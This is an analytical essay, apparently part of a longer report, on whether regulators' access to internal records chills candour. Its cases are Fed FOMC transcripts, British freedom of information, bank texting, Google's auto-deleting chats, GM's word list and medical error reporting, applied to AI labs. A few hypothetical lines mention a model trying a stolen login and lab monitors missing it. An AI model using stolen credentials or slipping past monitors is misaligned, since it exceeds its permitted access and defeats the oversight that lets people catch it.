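The FOMC has up to nineteen members: seven governors, one of whom chairs the committee, and twelve regional bank presidents. All join the discussion, but only twelve vote at any meeting. Until 1976, the Fed released detailed records of these meetings after five years, according to a 1993 report in The Independent. It then stopped writing them. Notes on the Crises (2026) explains that the Fed quietly kept unedited transcripts in case a lawsuit or a new policy forced it to produce the missing records. Staff typed up the tapes used for writing minutes, recorded over them, and put the typescripts in a drawer.

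Henry Gonzalez, chair of the House Banking Committee, had been pressing the Fed to publish a full record of FOMC meetings. Most FOMC members learned on a conference call on 15 October 1993 that transcripts of their past meetings existed (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018, *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*). Four days later, Fed chair Alan Greenspan told Gonzalez's committee that the tapes of meetings were routinely erased (The Christian Science Monitor, *Fed's Secretive Decisions Need 'Sunshine'*). None of the Fed officials who testified that day mentioned the full transcripts, according to The Texas Observer (1994). Under growing pressure, the Fed soon agreed to release the old transcripts after a five-year delay. In February 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings, which members had expected for some time.

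Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they believed nobody outside would know with what they said when they expected publication. Such comparisons are rare. If employees respond to outside access by writing less, there are no messages to study from afterward, and often nobody kept the earlier ones. The Fed taped its meetings both before and after the change. The change also came from Congress, not from members' dissatisfaction with their debates, and it surprised most of them. Four had found out earlier in 1993, but Hansen and colleagues' estimates tended to be larger when they excluded those four.

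Greenspan had told Congress that the committee could not work well if members worried that their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions" would become public. He predicted that publication would make the record bland and lead members to settle matters privately before the meeting.

### Fewer voiced disagreements

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested the first prediction on meetings from 1989 to 1997. At these meetings, Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members responded in turn, and the voting members then voted. Meade had coded from the transcripts whether each member agreed with the proposal or wanted a higher or lower rate. The study compared the committee's responses after the disclosure with those from before it.

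After 1993, members were less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan. Meade and Stasavage report that this held when they accounted for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts. As a check, they tested whether the release of transcripts had affected votes. It should not have, because the Fed had published votes all along, and they found no effect.

*How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007) gives the raw counts from Meade's data for voting members. It leaves out 1993 because it is hard to say when during that year members learned their debates would become public.

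| | 1989–92 (32 meetings) | 1994–97 (32 meetings) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opinions recorded | 325 | 320 |
| Voiced dissents | 48 (14.8%) | 27 (8.4%) |
| of which by governors | 17 | 5 |
| Dissenting votes | 35 (10.8%) | 13 (4.1%) |
| of which by governors | 16 | 2 |

Voiced dissent fell by 44 per cent, but that figure is a poor estimate of the effect of publishing transcripts. Dissenting votes fell by 63 per cent, and since votes were public in both periods, publishing transcripts cannot easily explain that fall. Whatever did explain it probably reduced voiced dissent too. Members may have had less to argue about because of the economy, although Swank and colleagues think conditions were, if anything, more volatile after 1993. Meade and Stasavage's adjustments address the problem of other causes, but there were too few dissents for the adjustments to remove it entirely.

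Coding speech by hand is also error-prone. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, first reported that voters disagreed with Greenspan's proposed rate in 28 per cent of their statements, and later corrected the figure to 11.8 per cent. The corrected figure still exceeded the 7.5 per cent of official votes that went against him.

Swank and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement moved elsewhere. They cite the memoir of Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002. He described the governors' Monday meetings, held the day before the FOMC met, as a real exchange of ideas, and the FOMC meetings themselves as "prepackaged presentations". The regional presidents did not attend the Monday meetings. This fits the table, where governors' voiced dissents fell by 71 per cent and presidents' by only 29 per cent. It also fits the later voting record, in which presidents cast 72 of the 76 dissenting votes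 between 1994 and 2013, although governors had cast almost half of all dissents since 1957 (Calomiris 2020).

But Meyer joined after the change, so he could not compare the Monday meetings with earlier ones. Greenspan was also becoming more dominant, and new governors may simply have agreed with him more. The evidence that discussion moved into private is suggestive, and it is stronger for the governors than for the committee as a whole.

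### Newcomers prepared more and conformed more

Hansen, McMahon and Prat thought earlier work had looked only for harm from disclosure. They suggest that people who expect an audience may also prepare more carefully. They call this the discipline effect and contrast it with conformity, the tendency to avoid standing out from the group.

To separate better preparation from conformity, the researchers studied two parts of the meeting. Members first gave their views on the economy, which they had weeks to prepare, so better preparation should show up mainly there. They then discussed what to do about interest rates. This required them to react to Greenspan and to one another, so conformity should show up mainly in that discussion.

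The main comparison covers 1989 to 1997 and the nineteen members serving when the transcripts came to light, giving about 900 observations, each of one member at one meeting. Hansen and colleagues counted words, statements, questions and numbers. They also used an algorithm that groups words into topics by how they occur together, with no topics defined in advance. It found forty topics in the transcripts of 149 meetings, including inflation and trade. Using Meade's coding as a guide, they estimated from a member's mix of topics how likely that member was to agree with Greenspan.

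A simple before-and-after comparison has several weaknesses. The economy changed, and the Fed edited the later transcripts differently, perhaps removing small interjections. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared members with different amounts of experience at the Fed. Outsiders know less about a newcomer's ability, so each meeting can do more to make or damage the newcomer's reputation. If concern for reputation drives the response to publication, newcomers should change most. Their equation for member *i* at meeting *t* is

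y(i,t) = α(i) + δ(t) + η × Exp(i,t) + φ × After(t) × Exp(i,t) + error.

Here y is a measure such as the number of questions, and Exp is years of experience at the Fed. The term α is a member's usual habits, and δ covers anything that affected everyone at a meeting, including the economy and the editing. After is 1 once members knew about the transcripts and 0 before. The coefficient φ measures how much the effect of a year's experience changed.

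The table gives the average change for all members and the extra change for a member with twenty fewer years of experience. All figures are percentages of the average before the disclosure.

| Measure | All members, economic discussion | All members, policy discussion | Extra for newcomers, economic discussion | Extra for newcomers, policy discussion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words | +9.5% | +29.9% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
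| Statements | No clear change | −15.7% | No clear difference | −33.7% |
| Questions | No clear change | −29.4% | No clear difference | −52.1% |
| Numbers mentioned | +53.2% | +44.6% | +48.1% | +77.8% |

Members spoke at greater length in the policy discussion but took fewer turns and asked fewer questions. Meyer had been told that presentations used to be more spontaneous, and that members began writing them out to sound coherent five years later. He soon began writing his out too.

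Newcomers brought more data to the economic discussion and covered a wider range of topics, perhaps because they had prepared more thoroughly. In the policy discussion, they spoke less often, kept to fewer topics and became more likely to go along with Greenspan. This last difference was only about three percentage points, much smaller than their withdrawal from back-and-forth discussion.

Some of these results are fragile. When Hansen and colleagues used the hand-coded dissents directly, newcomers and veterans did not differ significantly. They also reran the analysis with a false date for the change, October 1990. Only one measure showed a significant difference, which is reassuring. But the estimate of newcomers' extra use of numbers in the economic discussion was 47.5 per cent, almost the same as the real result, though too imprecise to distinguish from chance. That weakens one of the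 main signs of better preparation. The evidence from the policy discussion is stronger, because the false-date estimate there had the opposite sign to the real one.

### Whether the committee decided better

Hansen and colleagues measured influence to weigh preparation against conformity. They counted a member as influential if colleagues, especially influential ones, later took up the topics that member raised. After the disclosure, newcomers' influence from one meeting to the next rose relative to veterans' by 0.8 to 5.5 per cent, depending on how the researchers measured similarity between speakers. Newcomers' influence on Greenspan rose by 1.6 to 12.4 per cent.

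Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. They do not claim that interest-rate decisions improved. A policymaker can also take up a colleague's topic without learning anything true from it, and a well-organised script may be easier to follow than a hesitant but important doubt.

Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, estimated how often members were right. They used deliberations from 1970 to 2008 and a model in which each member has private information, a leaning towards higher or lower rates, and a wish to look expert. Transparency reduced dissent on average but raised the overall probability of a correct recommendation. Members did better in recessions and worse in booms. The main reason, by these estimates, was that members suppressed their leanings to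 look competent and unbiased.

Some dissent reflects a member's fixed preference, so dissent can fall without any loss of useful information. But nobody observes the correct interest rate directly, and these estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how members think.

The Bank of England tries to get the benefits of preparation without the conformity. Its rate-setters debate freely on one day and read prepared explanations of their positions on another, according to Hansen and colleagues. Since 2015, the bank has been committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, after a delay of eight years. Kevin Warsh, who reviewed the bank's practices in 2014, became chair of the Fed in 2026. In an interview described in Reuters' *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate, Warsh says* (2026), he complained that the tape recorder "still looms large" and called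 for more robust argument. In June, he declined to say which of the Fed's practices he would change (American Banker's *'We have a task force for that'*). Robert Hetzel, formerly of the Richmond Fed, wants the Fed to publish transcripts sooner to make members more accountable (Koroes, *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency*, 2026).

### British officials and freedom of information

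Britain's Freedom of Information Act, in force since 2005, lets anyone request information from public bodies. It has exemptions for policy advice, but officials often cannot be sure an exemption will hold. Critics feared officials would stop giving ministers frank advice in writing.

Researchers at University College London's Constitution Unit studied the Act's effects on central government, local government and Parliament (Burns Commission, *Note of meeting between Lord Burns and Professor Hazell*, 2015). *The Impact of Freedom of Information on Whitehall* (Hazell and Glover, 2011) drew on a two-year study of whether the Act had changed long-standing features of central government, including its culture of secrecy and the neutrality of its civil servants. A book on the same subject by Hazell, Worthy and Glover found "very little evidence" of a significant chilling effect (BBC, 2010).

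When the House of Commons Justice Committee reviewed the Act in 2012, it considered the Constitution Unit's research, which relied heavily on interviews with officials. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2012), the researchers concluded that the quality of advice had not suffered, but that written records were sometimes less full and frank than the advice itself. If that is right, ministers still heard the warnings, but someone reading the file later might not find them.

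The Justice Committee also heard from a witness who thought the Act had gone too far and had made government less frank. The committee could not settle the disagreement and left the existing protection for policy discussions in place. An independent commission under Lord Burns reviewed the Act again in 2015 and 2016, inviting written evidence and consulting experts, including Hazell. In March 2016, it concluded that the Act was generally working well. Worthy and Hazell note in *Disruptive or beneficial?* that this conclusion came as some surprise.

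Both reviews relied largely on testimony, some of it from the same researchers, and neither independently measured how officials wrote. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem.

Interviews can miss a chilling effect. Keeping proper records is part of an official's job, so officials who admit their records are thin are admitting they did that part badly. People may not notice that their habits have changed over several years, and those who joined after 2005 have no earlier habits to compare with. An official may also call a bland note good drafting, without remembering what she would once have added.

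Interviews can exaggerate the effect too. Ministers and senior officials who find requests embarrassing have a reason to say the Act damages government. Tony Blair, whose government passed it, later wrote that doing so had been foolish. Witnesses may blame the Act for changes that came from email, leaks or a prime minister's preference for informal meetings. They may also repeat a common belief that other people have stopped writing things down, even though they still write things down themselves.

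Comparing similar files from before and after 2005 would be more informative. Britain opens most government papers after about twenty years, so those from after 2005 are only now reaching the archives. Even then, researchers would see only what officials wrote, because Whitehall has no tape recordings to show what they said instead.

### How far this applies to an AI lab

Like FOMC members, a lab's staff are experts who argue about uncertain risks, and their standing depends partly on seeming competent. Junior researchers, like the Fed's newcomers, have less of a reputation to fall back on.

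The evidence also suggests that informal messages are more sensitive to outside access than formal documents. A formal risk assessment resembles the FOMC's economic discussion, because its author has time to prepare and may be more careful knowing that an outsider will read it. The researcher's post asking whether anyone else has seen a login attempt is closer to the questions that became rarer in the FOMC's policy discussion. Overseers may therefore improve assessments by reading the finished versions, but they are more likely to discourage discussion if they read the chat that led to them.

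But an FOMC member who spoke in 1995 knew that the public would not see the transcript until about 2000, when many members would have moved on and everyone would know how the economy had turned out. A regulator could read the researcher's post within months, during an active investigation, so the researcher probably feels more pressure to be careful.

A regulator can also use a lab's internal messages against the company, and perhaps question their authors under oath. FOMC members risked embarrassment and worse job prospects for a poor forecast, but not legal penalties. British officials don't normally face punishment when a frank memo is released. Neither case shows how fear of enforcement affects candor, and that fear may be what worries a lab's lawyers most. The benefits of preparation may also shrink if the regulator is looking for evidence of wrongdoing, since careful analysis then earns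 the writer little credit.

Other differences weaken the pressure on lab staff. FOMC members knew that the Fed would publish almost everything they said, under their names, whereas most of a lab's messages will never reach an outsider. In this respect, lab staff are more like British officials, who know that someone could request a document but that usually nobody will. The weak evidence of harm in Britain is therefore relevant, even though the people who request documents there have no power to punish officials.

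Lab staff also have more ways to talk off the record than FOMC members did. At an FOMC meeting, anyone who wanted to influence the whole committee had to speak on tape. The governors worked in the same buildings, so they could talk beforehand more easily than the presidents, who worked in other cities. Most lab researchers also work near their colleagues, and they can message each other privately by phone. Worthy (2025) warns in *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20* that private messaging among British officials could undermine what the Act has achieved.

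## When staff take sensitive talk off the record

The largest body of evidence on private messaging at work comes from US banks and brokers. The law requires them to keep their staff's business messages, and since 2021 regulators have penalised about a hundred firms whose employees used personal apps instead. Many of those employees may not have been hiding anything, which weakens the evidence. Records from Google and General Motors, which worried mainly about lawsuits, show much more clearly why people there wrote as they did.

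### Texting at banks and brokers

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, requires brokers to keep all messages, including internal ones, that relate to their "business as such". Under Rule 17a-4, a firm must keep these messages for at least three years and produce them when SEC examiners ask, even if the examiners don't suspect wrongdoing. A narrower rule for investment advisers covers messages about subjects such as recommendations, advice and orders.

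Firms must also review their own staff's messages under rules from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers under the SEC. Large firms usually run software that flags certain words or phrases, and compliance staff read the flagged messages along with a sample of the rest. A broker who types in the firm's chat system knows that someone in compliance may read the message this week and that an examiner could read it next year. Neither would see a text sent from a personal phone. Regulators call this off-channel communication, meaning work talk on an app or device that the employer does not record.

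The SEC began a campaign against off-channel communications in December 2021 with a $125 million penalty for JPMorgan. By January 2025, it had brought roughly 100 actions and collected more than $2 billion, according to *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (Choe and Patrone, 2026). Penalties in the last group of cases ranged from $600,000 to $12 million. Compliance Week's *Table* lists a total of nearly $3.6 billion, including fines from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures and swaps. Firms admitted their failures and had to hire independent consultants to review their policies.

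The people texting were often senior. In cases from September 2024, the SEC found unapproved messaging at several levels of the firms, including their leadership, and said the missing records had hindered its investigations (PLANADVISER). JPMorgan admitted that managing directors, who were among those responsible for enforcing its policy, had used their own phones for business.

Enforcement then slowed sharply. Paul Atkins, who became SEC chair in 2025, called the agency's handling of these cases "not the way a regulator should act" (ThinkAdvisor, *SEC Chief*, 2025). In March 2026, commissioner Mark Uyeda told investment advisers that the SEC would no longer prioritise cases that involved only off-channel messages (Nicodemus, 2026). FINRA still brings occasional cases, and fined one broker $750,000 in January 2026.

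The duty to keep messages remains. The SEC refused to undo its earlier settlements, and in February 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let it pursue a record-keeping claim against the broker Arete Wealth Management. Arete had argued that the rule was too vague and that SEC commissioners had criticised its enforcement. The judge replied that the rules "say what they say". In May, fund managers asked the SEC to rewrite the parallel rule for investment advisers (ICI's *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026)).

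### Convenience or fear

Most of what is known about these cases suggests that staff acted out of convenience. JPMorgan admitted that its employees did not hide the practice inside the firm, as they probably would have if they had been worried about compliance staff. The consultants Beck and Dickinson write in *Roundup* that many of the penalised firms had committed no other substantive violation. The practice also occurred at Qatalyst Partners, which had worked on the problem for at least sixteen years. It still had to report itself to the SEC, which found a violation but imposed no fine. Two commissioners dissented even from that decision, because they doubted that firms had any achievable way to comply.

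Some people did want to keep their messages from being read. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC during the campaign, defended it by saying that convenience explained only some brokers' use of private apps (ThinkAdvisor's *6 Must-Know Tips for Compliant Texting* (2025)). In the Arete case, the SEC alleges that brokers texted investors about an oil and gas offering, later exposed as a fraud, to keep their own firm from seeing the messages. If the allegation is true, the brokers feared being read, but this was concealment rather than a chilling effect, because what they held back was not lawful and useful speech.

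The cases also provide little evidence about whether staff moved warnings off the record. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that firms admitted to texts about "the business of their employers" and about investment recommendations and advice, which are ordinary dealing. The best-known accounts give no example of an employee moving a concern about risk to a private phone, but regulators had no particular reason to look for one, and nobody has published the messages in bulk.

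Critics of the campaign complained that it turned every hallway conversation into something a firm had to preserve. Some of the bankers' texts may have replaced such conversations, which the firm's archive would never have held, while others may have replaced emails, which it would have. The totals don't distinguish between the two, so they don't measure how much frank discussion left the record.

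The fines do seem to have changed firms' behaviour. Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* argues that, despite Atkins's criticism, the campaign boosted firms' efforts to keep records. But firms comply by capturing their bankers' texts, and bankers who know this can make those texts as bland as their emails. The main lesson for AI labs is that researchers' use of a private messaging app is, by itself, poor evidence that they are afraid of anyone.

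### Google's disappearing chats

Google employees often wrote down why they were moving a conversation to another channel. *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Ad Tech)* compiles many of the relevant court documents. Ben Edelman, who compiled it, is a longtime critic of Google, but the page is mostly quotations from the filings and the judge.

In September 2008, as Google faced several legal and regulatory disputes, its general counsel, Kent Walker, sent employees a memo asking them to think twice before writing about "hot topics". The memo also announced that "off the record" would become the default setting in Google's chat tool. That setting deleted conversations after 24 hours unless a participant turned history on, while Google continued to archive email.

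A Google training course called "Communicate with Care" taught employees that an off-the-record chat was better than an email for discussing a sensitive subject because Google would not retain the chat. The Justice Department, which sued Google over its advertising business in January 2023, also accused the company of using the course to show employees how to make an ordinary email look like a request for legal advice.

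A company normally suspends automatic deletion for the people involved once it expects a lawsuit. Google left it on and asked those employees to save relevant chats themselves, one conversation at a time. According to the Justice Department, nobody at Google checked whether they did, and the practice continued for years, until after the advertising suit.

The department filed nine pages of examples from the chats that survived, which 404 Media's *Here's 22 Examples of Google Employees Trying to Avoid Creating Evidence* brought to wider notice. Most are short requests to turn the history off. Three episodes say more about candour:

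- In a 2020 chat, an employee remarked that a plan could be carried out "in a way that leads to law suits", then noticed that the history was on. The chat ended there.
- In January 2020, a member of a group discussing advertising policy suggested a new thread, with history off, that would leave out one colleague because he was under a legal hold, the instruction to preserve his messages.
- Another employee asked a colleague to turn the history off and suggested a video call if that wasn't possible.

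The first example comes closest of these cases to a warning that someone cut short, but it concerned legal risk, not physical danger, and the two people may well have finished the conversation elsewhere. In the second, the duty to preserve messages gave colleagues a reason to exclude someone from a discussion, which the duty's designers surely didn't intend. The plaintiffs picked all of these examples to make Google look bad, so they don't show how common the behaviour was. But the examples do show that some people changed what they wrote, and to whom, because an outsider might read it, which makes them better evidence of motive than the bank cases.

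It is less clear whether Google's employees spoke less frankly to one another. The Justice Department described the chats as one of the only places where staff felt free to write candidly about the issues in the case, so deletion may have protected candour inside the company while destroying the evidence of it. However, in another case, brought by the games company Epic, the plaintiffs alleged that employees chided colleagues for being honest when chat history was on (Edelman, in *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*).

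Three federal judges considered the missing chats, and Edelman, in *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*, quotes criticism of the company from all of them.

| Case | The judge's view | What the judge did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epic's suit over Google's app store | James Donato found that Google had intentionally and systematically suppressed evidence | Allowed the jury to infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google |
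| The government's suit over search | Amit Mehta was "taken aback" by how far Google went to avoid a paper trail | Imposed no sanction |
| The government's suit over advertising | Leonie Brinkema found a systematic disregard of the rules on evidence that "may well be sanctionable" | Imposed no sanction in the ruling on liability |

Donato called Google's conduct "a frontal assault on the fair administration of justice" and vowed to find out who was responsible (GigaLaw's *Judge Vows to Investigate Google for Deleting Evidence* (2023)). He told jurors they could infer that the deleted chats were unfavourable to Google, but he did not require them to. Legal Dive repeated a press report that wrongly said he had told them to assume this. The jurors found for Epic on every count in less than four hours, but nobody knows how much the chats influenced them.

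Mehta and Brinkema decided their cases without juries, and both found Google liable on other evidence, so an inference from the missing chats would not have changed the result. Brinkema had warned at an August 2024 hearing that the deletions would damage the credibility of Google's witnesses, and called the Walker memo an "incredible smoking gun". Still, a company lawyer looking only at formal penalties could conclude that Google received little punishment for fifteen years of disappearing chats.

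### The General Motors word list

Google's policy affected how long messages lasted, whereas GM tried to control the words in them. The *Consent Order* (2014), GM's settlement with the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reproduces the training slides in which GM advised engineers to avoid the word "defect". GM admitted in the settlement that it had not reported the faulty ignition switch within the required five working days, and it paid $35 million, the legal maximum at the time.

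The slides come from a 31 January 2008 session for engineers who worked on car interiors. GM's presenters showed headlines about recalls and quoted internal memos from Ford and DaimlerChrysler, one of which lawyers had used against DaimlerChrysler at trial. They asked the engineers to consider how they would react if a newspaper or television station reported anything they said or did. The presenters also warned that a casual tone in an email could make a serious safety risk look worse when someone took the email out of context.

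A slide headed "Judgment Words" listed dozens of terms to avoid. Engineers probably had little need for some of them, such as "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus". But the list also included "dangerous", "serious", "failed", "problem" and "safety", which are hard to avoid when discussing whether a car is safe. The next slide suggested replacements.

| Instead of | Engineers should write |
| --- | --- |
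| Problem | Issue, condition, matter |
| Safety | Has potential safety implications |
| Failed | A measurement, such as "Broke & separated 10mm" |
| Good, bad | Above, below or exceeds specification |
| Defect | Does not perform to design |

Some of this is sound advice. An engineer learns more from the length of a crack than from the word "failed", and the slides also included an instruction to make sure that someone dealt with every risk staff identified. But the words "defect" and "safety" had legal consequences, because a carmaker had to notify NHTSA within five days of deciding that a vehicle had a safety-related defect. An engineer who used the substitutes for both words could describe the fault in detail without stating the conclusion that triggered this duty.

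GM had applied the same standard to employees who drove company cars. It reviewed ten weeks of their safety comments and judged that 34 per cent contained inappropriate language, such as opinions. It gave "Dangerous ... almost caused accident" as an example of an unhelpful comment, and preferred a report that windscreen wipers ran for three or four seconds and then stopped for seven or eight minutes. The wiper report is more useful to whoever has to repair the wipers, but a near-accident is also a fact, and a manager deciding which fault to investigate first would want to know about it.

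The dates don't support blaming the word list for the ignition-switch disaster. GM engineers had classed the Cobalt's stalls as a non-safety issue years before the 2008 session, because they thought a driver could steer a stalled car to the side of the road, according to a passage from Valukas's report for GM. The passage is quoted by the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group that disputes other parts of the report. The bulletin that went to dealers and NHTSA in December 2005 left out the word "stall," which an earlier draft had included. CNNMoney reported Valukas's finding that GM regarded "stall" as a "hot" word because it might suggest that the company should recall the car.

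So GM already had a habit of avoiding certain words before the slides made it part of a training course. The slides may have reinforced the habit during the six years before the recall. The habit could also have kept information from the regulator. In 2007 and again in 2010, NHTSA reviewed reports of Cobalt airbags that had not deployed and decided it had too little data to open an investigation, according to the US Department of Transportation. GM had not told NHTSA about the defect. It is impossible to know whether one word in a 2005 bulletin would have changed either decision.

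Other causes were probably larger. GM's committees missed the link between the switch and the airbags, and they rejected fixes as too costly (MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014)). The engineer responsible for the switch approved a stronger version in 2006 without giving it a new part number, which confused later investigators about why only older cars seemed to fail. Valukas's team interviewed more than 230 people and reviewed over 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. The team found no order against taking notes at safety meetings, although some employees believed that the lawyers didn't want any taken. A company would find it harder to correct a belief like that than to withdraw an order.

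When it announced the settlement, NHTSA (2014) criticised GM for discouraging words that engineers needed. The consent order required GM to train employees to discuss defects and their consequences openly, and to disavow statements like those in the slides. GM also had to maintain a way for employees to report safety concerns and enforce its policy against retaliation. These commitments have no end date, unlike most of the order, which lasted three years. Here, a regulator that obtained internal documents used them to demand plainer writing. But the order did not require a comparison of how engineers wrote before and after, so its effect on candour is unknown.

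### What penalties for lost records can achieve

The law responds to disappearing messages mainly by imposing a duty to preserve them, backed in federal lawsuits by penalties under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. If a company was merely careless, a judge can only repair the harm, for example by letting the other side present evidence about the deletion. A judge can presume that the lost messages were unfavourable only if the company destroyed them deliberately. Before 2015, some federal courts also allowed that presumption for negligence. Intent is hard to prove because a company can have innocent reasons for deleting old chats. In the advertising case, Google argued that the government had not shown intent, harm or even that any relevant chat was missing. The last argument shows why the rule is hard to enforce, since deleting a message destroys the best evidence of what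 it said.

The presumption could hurt a careful company. Suppose an AI lab's engineers discussed a leaky test environment in a chat, took the problem seriously and fixed most of it. If the lab deletes the chat and an accident follows, a jury may imagine something far worse than what the engineers wrote. The lab therefore has a reason to keep evidence of its diligence. Regulators have also tried to strengthen the duty to preserve messages. In January 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department announced that their standard demands would expressly cover workplace chat tools and self-deleting messages.

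None of these rules requires anyone to put a warning in writing. The brokers' rule and the general duty to preserve apply only to messages that exist, and a researcher who phones a colleague has destroyed nothing. Mehta observed in the search case that Google had trained its employees rather effectively not to create bad evidence. A judge can punish a company for deleting a chat, but has much less basis for punishing one whose employees followed such training and never wrote the message.

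Under the simple model of the choice to write, preserving messages could even make them less candid. When outsiders read half of all messages, a plain warning is worth 60 to the researcher, a hedged one 78 and a spoken one 70, so she hedges. Suppose that her lab then deletes chats after a day, which cuts the chance of an outside reader from 0.5 to 0.05, and that managers can ignore a short-lived message as easily as a spoken remark. Plain writing is then worth 100 − 5 = 95, against 80 − 1 = 79 for hedging and 70 for speaking, so she writes plainly. If a court order stops the deletion, the original figures return and she hedges again.

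Google's records allow a rough check on this prediction. When the company suspended automatic deletion, the number of substantive chats it handed over from at least two trial witnesses rose eightfold. Most of the increase probably came from chats that Google would previously have deleted, so it is mainly a measure of lost evidence. But it also shows that these witnesses kept discussing their work in chats after deletion stopped, since Google would have had little to hand over if they had moved to video calls.

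Two witnesses chosen by the plaintiffs can't settle the matter, and a count of messages doesn't show how frank they were. Comparing the wording of Google's chats before and after the change would be the obvious test, but Google deleted most of the earlier ones. The surviving chats come largely from conversations where someone had turned the history on, and people may have been more careful in those. On the available evidence, penalties for lost records can stop a company from erasing what its staff write. There is no good evidence that the penalties make people write more frankly, and they don't reduce what an employee may lose if an outsider reads her messages.

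## Medicine: whether legal protection makes staff report errors

US states have long kept some of what clinicians write about their mistakes out of patients' malpractice suits, and Congress added a national protection in 2005. These laws are meant to reduce what clinicians may lose if an outsider reads what they wrote. If fear of lawsuits is the main reason clinicians keep quiet, the laws should have led to much more reporting.

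The argument for protection reached its widest audience through *To Err Is Human*, a 1999 report from the Institute of Medicine, a body that advised the US government on health. The Institute estimated that preventable errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. It blamed faulty systems more than careless individuals, and concluded that hospitals needed to collect and study far more information about errors. It also claimed that staff stayed silent because lawyers could obtain what they wrote. *The Poor State of Health Care Quality in the U.S.* (Hyman and Silver, 2005) points out that the Institute cited no studies for this claim, though it cited hundreds for its others.

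### What the law protects

The older protection is peer-review privilege. After a bad outcome, a committee of clinicians may examine whether a colleague's care was good enough. *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (Schwartz, 2013) reports that every US state keeps at least some of the committee's work out of discovery, but the protection varies in strength. Some states cover hospitals but not outpatient clinics, and states differ on who may claim the privilege. Federal courts often refuse to apply it when someone sues under federal law, for example over discrimination. A surgeon who speaks frankly to a committee may therefore not know how well the law protects what she says.

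The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 was meant to give reports firmer protection across the country. Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because two vials look alike. Under the Act, her report would travel as follows:

1. She records the drug and the patient's reaction in the medical record. She also files an incident report, in which she adds that the vials sit side by side and that a colleague nearly made the same mistake last week.
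2. The hospital sends the incident report to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that it has chosen to work with. A federal health research agency certifies these organisations. Insurers, regulators and the bodies that accredit hospitals cannot serve as one.
3. Because the hospital collected the report for this purpose and actually sent it, the report becomes "patient safety work product". With limited exceptions, nobody can obtain it by subpoena or through discovery.
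4. The organisation studies the report alongside others and advises the hospital. It may also submit the report to a national database, after a contractor has removed the details that would identify anyone.

The Act does not protect the medical record, billing and discharge information, or other original records. The patient's lawyer can therefore learn which drug the nurse gave and what happened next, and can question her under oath, but cannot get her remark about the vials from the incident report. A criminal court can sometimes obtain a protected report if a judge first reads it in private and finds evidence of a crime that is not reasonably available elsewhere. The Act also forbids hospitals from punishing employees who report in good faith.

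If a lab had the same protection, investigators could still obtain the transcript of a model trying a stolen login, but they might not be able to obtain a researcher's written analysis of why the monitors missed it. Participation is voluntary, so a hospital can choose not to work with any patient safety organisation.

Twenty years on, some hospitals still do not trust the Act's legal protections. The Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services interviewed staff at five patient safety organisations and four hospitals, along with outside experts, for its review, *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025). Some interviewees credited the protections with encouraging hospitals to take part. Others described hospitals that stayed away, or shared little, because they feared courts would not uphold the privilege. State courts have disagreed about what the Act covers,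 and some hospitals said that state inspectors had asked for protected material.

The national database has had the most trouble collecting reports. It received 200,110 in 2022, from only three of the organisations that work with hospitals, although one organisation alone collects about 500,000 a year. Part of the reason is that the database accepts only one format, converting reports into it costs money, and hospitals get little useful analysis in return. Some hospitals also fear that the department will see their reports and punish them, even though its agencies have no access to identifiable reports. HHS OIG did not estimate how much of the shortfall comes from this fear.

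Legal protection can also be abused. Experts at one patient advocacy group told HHS OIG that hospitals may report an event to a patient safety organisation just to keep it from the patient's family. HHS OIG did not establish whether this happens, but a lab would have the same incentive if it could make a document secret by sending it to a friendly outside body.

### When protection disappeared, or seemed to

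In November 2004, by contrast, Florida voters approved Amendment 7 to the state constitution, which overrode much of the state's peer-review privilege. The amendment gives patients a right to see a hospital's or doctor's records of "any adverse medical incident", including incidents that harmed other patients. It keeps the identities of patients private, but not those of staff. In 2008, the Florida Supreme Court applied the amendment to records that already existed when voters approved it, including those that clinicians had written under a promise of confidentiality.

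Hospitals hoped the federal Act would restore legal protection. But in 2017 the same court ruled in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* that the Act did not protect incident reports that Florida law required hospitals to keep. The Act therefore did less for staff in Florida than elsewhere, even though they had more reason to want its protection.

Amendment 7 could offer a good test of the chilling effect because voters imposed it on hospitals at a known date. A fair test would compare internal reports per thousand patients in Florida with those in similar states, before and after 2004, and check them against harm found in medical records. Florida's report counts alone could mislead, because hospitals across the country were expanding their reporting systems in the same years, so a chilling effect might appear only as slower growth in reporting. Hospitals' predictions that staff would stop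 reporting cannot replace this comparison, because hospitals were also concerned about their own legal costs.

In Britain, a mere belief about what a court had seen caused alarm. In 2015, a jury convicted Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician in Leicester, of gross negligence manslaughter over the death of Jack Adcock, a six-year-old boy with sepsis. In January 2018, the High Court ordered her removal from the medical register at the request of the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in August.

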